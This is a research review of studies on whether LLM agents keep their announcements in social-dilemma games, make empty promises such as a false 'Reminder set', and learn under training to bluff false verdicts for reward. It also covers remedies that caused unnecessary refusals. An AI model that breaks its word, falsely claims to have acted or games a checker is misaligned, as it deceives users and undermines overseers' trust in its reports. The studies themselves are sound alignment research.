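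A model that ignored its assigned announcement would still match it by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and a sixth of the time in the three games with six actions, so it would depart from it in two thirds of scenarios on average. GPT-5-mini departed from its announcement in 66.7% of scenarios whether there were three, four or five players, so the announcement apparently had no effect on its actions. Seven of the other eight models had lower rates, which suggests that their announcements influenced them somewhat. A model like GPT-5-mini would earn no mutual-information bonus here, because its announcements don't help predict its actions.

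### Departures that harm nobody

The researchers also classified each departure by its effect on the model's payoff and on the group, assuming that the other players did what they had announced. According to the averages in their tables, about half of the departures helped the model without harming the group, just over a quarter helped the model at the group's expense, and the rest did not benefit the model.

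In Weakest Link, one of the games, a model can break its announcement without harming anyone. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose a model has announced 5, the lowest announcement among the others is 2, and the others do what they announced. If the model keeps its word, it loses 4, because its extra effort doesn't raise the group's lowest. If it lowers its effort to 2, it earns 2 and the others' earnings don't change.

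The table shows the gain from breaking an announcement in five situations, calculated from the games' payoff rules. Each situation has five players, and the other four do what they announced.

| Game | The model's announcement and the situation | Model's gain from departing | Loss to each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill equally | "Cheap dish", and all the others order cheap dishes | 3.8 | 1.2 |
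| Public Goods, where players share a fund | "Contribute 5 tokens" | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | "Volunteer", and someone else also volunteers | 1 | 0 |
| Weakest Link | "Effort 5", and the lowest effort among the others is 2 | 6 | 0 |
| El Farol Bar, which is fun only if fewer than half the players go | "Stay home", and only one other player goes | 10 | 0 |

If the announcement is fixed, a match bonus κ makes the model keep it when κ exceeds the gain from departing. A bonus of 4 would protect the other players in the first two situations and leave the model free to adjust in the last two, but it would also make the model volunteer needlessly in the third. A bonus above 10 would make the model keep all five announcements, even though keeping three of them benefits nobody. The bonus discourages harmful and harmless departures equally because it doesn't depend on what the other players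 lose.

### What the models wrote about breaking their word

To find out whether the models recognised that they were breaking an announcement, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and score each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the reasoning didn't mention the announcement. About half of the departures scored 1, with the share ranging from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

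*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* concludes that most models usually break promises without expressing any awareness of it. This depends on whether a score of 3, which the judge gave to neutral language such as "changing my mind", counts as expressing no awareness. Scores of 1 and 2 alone made up more than half of the broken promises for only four of the nine models.

GPT-5.1 gave the highest score to any reasoning that considered whether others might not do what they announced, so that score doesn't necessarily indicate deceit either. In one such case, Claude announced it would catch two fish from a shared lake but caught none, reasoning that the other players' figures might be unreliable and that the lake could collapse.

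The reasoning is also limited evidence of what led to each choice. The prompt called for only a brief explanation, and some companies filter their models' reasoning before releasing it. In one Qwen3-30B response, the reasoning supported keeping to the announcement of zero fish and concluded that zero was best, but the recorded action was five. Either the model's action didn't match its conclusion or the answer was recorded incorrectly.

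A match bonus avoids this problem because it compares only the announcement and the action, so it would penalise a careless departure as much as a calculated one. If models often depart from their announcements because they fail to take them into account, a match bonus may work better than a penalty based on detecting deceptive reasoning.

### Plans made before the announcement

In *When Agents Lie*, the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents first wrote private plans, then made their announcements in turn, with each agent able to see the earlier ones. They then chose their actions privately. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and gave one another trust scores, which appeared in the next round's prompt.

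The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, with 20 repetitions of each set-up. In groups of copies of one model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama broke 10.2% in the fishing game and 98.6% in El Farol Bar.

The private plans make it possible to compare each message with an intention, which Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't do for Cicero. There are four possible patterns.

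| Announcement matches the plan (sincere)? | Action matches the announcement (truthful)? | Match bonus | Highest rate in any same-model group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | κ | 100%, Claude in Weakest Link |
| Yes | No | None | 34.4%, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma |
| No | Yes | κ | 22.0%, Claude in El Farol Bar |
| No | No | None | 98.6%, Llama in El Farol Bar |

When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to. In the groups that broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the departures were already in the agents' private plans. Across all the same-model groups, about 80% were. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's departures were in its plan.

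A match bonus would therefore mostly penalise GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma for making promises it never planned to keep, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma for changing its plan after announcing it.

These plans may exaggerate how much of the deception was deliberate. The prompt asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. It also told the agents to maximise their own outcome. An agent that spoke late in the round might also change its plan after hearing the others. If it announced the new plan, the researchers would still count the announcement as deceptive because it did not match the old one.

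### Honest announcements of selfish acts

Over the ten rounds, groups of Claude agents playing the Diner's Dilemma became more truthful without a bonus. In this game, ordering the expensive dish is always better for the individual, but everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. Every agent broke its announcement in the first round. The rate of broken announcements fell to 6% in the second round and then stayed between 12% and 28%. The average payoff barely moved from 2, so the agents were still ordering the expensive dish but now mostly announced that they would.

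This is the outcome predicted earlier for two players who both receive a large match bonus in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent loses little by changing its words if the others already distrust it. A bonus might have made the Claude agents truthful sooner, but it would have given them no reason to order cheaply.

In the Public Goods game, the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both became truthful, but their announcements led to cooperation only among the Claude agents. Both models broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. Each player starts with 5 tokens, and the group's average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. By the last round, the GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 on average, which implies that they contributed almost nothing. The Claude agents earned 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens.

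In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements but earned an average of 2.99. This resembles a code in which each announcement means its opposite, but the agents hardly ever varied the announcement or the order, so the announcements carried almost no information and would have earned almost no mutual-information bonus. They would have earned almost no match bonus either.

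Adding a match bonus of κ to Llama's ordinary reward might have made this group worse off. An agent could earn κ by announcing the cheap dish and ordering it as before, but it could earn κ plus 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish it had announced. If every agent ordered the expensive dish, their average ordinary payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

### Groups that mix models

The researchers also mixed different models in one group, and some earned much less than others. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and the others 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the others 2.62.

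*When Agents Lie* attributes these gaps to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On this account, Llama treats them as commitments and orders cheaply when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding.

The results with Claude fit this explanation poorly. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. But the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they usually told Llama correctly what they would order. Llama also tended to order cheaply when playing with copies of itself, and this habit may explain more of its losses. Llama didn't always earn less than its partners, either. Two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

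The paper also reports that mixed groups of GPT-5.2 and Claude learned to announce their expensive orders truthfully by the fourth round. If so, they could have broken at most 30% of their announcements over the ten rounds. Groups with one GPT-5.2 agent and four Claude agents stayed within that limit, but groups with one Claude agent and four GPT-5.2 agents broke between 44% and 76% of their announcements.

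Whatever the explanation, these groups show a risk of training only some agents with a match bonus. An agent trained with the bonus might keep its promises to partners that don't keep theirs. The bonus wouldn't teach it to judge whether a partner's announcement is credible.

### Stated decisions and stated reasons

Despite the high rates of broken announcements, Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that language models can usually carry out their own decisions. Wang had language models play poker and asked some of them to write their reasoning, then a line naming their decision, such as "call" or "raise". The simulator carried out an action that the model gave separately in the same answer.

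The stated decision and the action disagreed in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. However, only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's answers contained the decision line.

This doesn't conflict with the results on announcements. The decision line was part of the model's working, not a message to the other players, so the model couldn't gain by naming one action and taking another. The agents that announced a cheap dish and ordered an expensive one usually followed their private plans. In both cases, the model's private writing predicted its action better than its messages to others did.

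Wang also showed that the apparent rate of disagreement depends on how it is measured. It rose to 26.4% for Claude Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini when a program tried to find the decision in the free text of the reasoning, because players often consider several actions before choosing and the program picked out the wrong one.

A match bonus based on such a program would be unreliable. Suppose there are two possible acts and the program misreads one announcement in four. A truthful agent then receives the bonus 75% of the time, but a liar also receives it 25% of the time. The truthful agent's average bonus is only κ/2 higher than the liar's, so the designer would have to double the bonus to get the same effect. Training might also reinforce wording that the program misreads in the agent's favour. Asking agents to announce their acts in a fixed format avoids most of this problem.

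Wang found more disagreement between the models' decisions and the reasons they gave for them. In a further test, Claude Haiku had to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to pay off, the rule it was following, and its decision. In one example, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7%. Its stated rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the chance it needed by more than 5 percentage points, but it decided to call because the hand seemed weak.

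Claude Haiku's decisions differed from Wang's reference strategy in 731 of 1,928 usable answers. In about a third of the errors that Wang could trace to a cause, as in this one, the model's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke its own rule. In 99.5% of these cases, the model chose a more cautious action than the rule required. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's traceable errors.

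A match bonus would miss these errors because the model writes "call" and then calls. To penalise them, a designer would have to compare the decision with the preceding reasoning. That is possible here because the model writes out its rule and its numbers, but it would be much harder with ordinary prose.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

In the studies described so far, the agents could always have done what they announced. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot might say "I'll remind you tomorrow" although it runs only when the user writes to it. The user may then rely on a reminder that will never arrive.

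Tang and colleagues count three kinds of reply as failures. The first is an empty commitment, a promise that the agent's tools and set-up give it no way to keep. The second is a promise that the agent could keep by calling a tool, such as a scheduler, but the agent doesn't call it. The third is a false claim to have already acted, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set no reminder.

Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and later deliveries, and varied whether the agent had a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their own limits. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more advanced model, failed in 4.4%. It mostly avoided failures by declining or asking questions. Like the smaller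 models, it sometimes promised to act without calling the tool it needed.

These figures don't show how often such promises occur in ordinary use. More than half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, because public chat logs contained almost no suitable examples. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. Compared with human reviewers, it tended to flag too many failures.

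A match bonus works poorly against empty promises because of when the training program checks them. If training ends with the conversation, the program can't check whether the reminder arrived. If it waits until the next day, it can withhold κ, but the agent has no way to earn the bonus by sending the reminder, so it can only learn to stop promising one. The mutual-information bonus helps even less, because an agent that always promises a reminder and never sends one gets the same zero bonus as an agent that always says it can't send reminders.

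Tang and colleagues check an agent's promise when the agent makes it, by comparing it with the tools the agent has and the tools it has just used. A designer could turn this check into an immediate reward. But the check only tests whether the agent called a suitable tool, not whether it got the details right, so an agent trained on it could still earn the reward after setting a reminder for the wrong day.

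The researchers also tried three remedies that didn't involve training:

- They told the model when it would run and what it could remember. This cut the smaller models' failures nearly in half when they had no means of doing what the user asked, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler.
- They gave the model a list of its abilities with an instruction to use the right tool or say no. This removed most failures, but it also caused the largest increase in refusals of requests that the model could have carried out.
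- They ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any reply that it flagged. This removed more failures and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

A correlation reward could also lead to unnecessary refusals, since an agent can avoid a penalty by staying silent and earn the reward by promising only things that are easy to do.

### Reports and apologies after an act

"Reminder set" reports a past act rather than promising a future one. An agent that has made a promise can earn the match bonus by changing what it does, but an agent writing a report can change only its words, because the act is already done.

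A reward for true reports also wouldn't commit the agent to anything. An agent could order the expensive dish every night, admit it every time and collect the full reward. Its reports would help others decide whether to trust it, but a new partner could use them to predict its next action only if its habits stayed the same.

An apology refers to a past act and often implies that the speaker will behave differently. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether apologies by language models lead to cooperation. They told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, and each agent decided whether to apologise. The agents then saw each other's decisions and chose their next actions. As with the assigned announcements, the earlier round had never taken place, so any apology was for an act the agent hadn't chosen.

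The four models behaved differently. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited but continued to defect even when the other agent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated. In a second experiment, agents could attach compensation to an apology by increasing their own penalty and reducing the other agent's. After one agent defected against a cooperating partner, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral.

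A match bonus could apply to apologies only if the codebook treated them as promises to cooperate. It would then penalise Mistral's apologies, but it would also penalise an agent that sincerely regretted the last round and defected in the next because it expected the other side to defect. Ufeoshi and colleagues likewise caution that defecting after an apology doesn't prove the apology was insincere.

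### Training models to give honest verdicts

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *When Agents Lie* didn't train their models, but both propose penalties for broken announcements as a next step. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a training study on a related problem, suggests some of the difficulties. It rewarded language models for verdicts about computer programs and logic puzzles. The verdicts concerned the task rather than the model's own conduct, so this wasn't a correlation reward. But the model could gain from a false verdict that nobody could detect, and the same danger exists when a model reports on its own work.

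In the programming task, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns an amount *r* only if a test confirms the failure. If it says "correct", it always earns an amount *b*, even if the program has a bug.

Suppose a program has a bug and the model finds a valid example with probability *p* when it tries. It then earns *pr* on average for the honest verdict and *b* for the bluff, so honesty is more profitable when

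*pr* > *b*

One of the models initially found a valid example in 73.5% of its attempts, so a confirmed bug had to earn more than 1.36 times as much as a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this condition with two programming models, four versions of a logic task, and a set of mathematics problems where the model could answer "I don't know". No run that started above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing.

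The condition is only a first approximation because the model also learns from correct programs at the same time. Each reward for rightly calling one of these "correct" makes the model slightly more likely to call buggy programs "correct" too. Runs slightly above the threshold therefore became less honest at first, then recovered once the model's answers about the correct programs had stabilized.

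The success rate *p* also changes during training. To test how much this mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control in which honest verdicts earned *r* at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the real test rewarded improvement. In one version of the logic task, they set *pr* at 95% of *b*, slightly below the threshold. In all four runs with the real test, the model lost much of its honesty and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles. In all four runs with random rewards, the model ended up bluffing.

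Starting with a generous reward also helped. On a harder version of the logic task, the researchers first trained the model with a reward well above the threshold and then lowered *pr* to 92% of *b*. In three runs, the model stayed honest on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles. When they used the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 training steps it was still at most 47%.

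However, a larger reward for honesty wasn't always better. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two programming models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. They called the rest buggy, though that answer could never earn a reward because no input makes a correct program fail. The strong reward for finding real bugs had also led the models to report bugs in programs that had none.

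A designer who rewards reports on past actions could face the same problem. If a model admits "I broke the rule at step 12", a checker only has to look at step 12, but verifying "I broke no rules" requires checking everything the model did. If the designer rewards the second claim whenever a limited check finds nothing, the model is rewarded for lying about any violation the check misses. Suppose that reward is 1 and the checker accepts 70% of true admissions. The reward for an accepted admission must then be more than about 1.43 for the model to do better by admitting a violation the check would miss. But a much larger reward might lead the model to admit things it hadn't done.

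Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff. Before training, they had fitted a simple program, called a linear probe, to read the right verdict from that activity. On the easier logic task, the probe could still read the right verdict after the model had stopped giving it. The model evidently still had the information it needed to answer honestly, although the reward had trained it to say something else.
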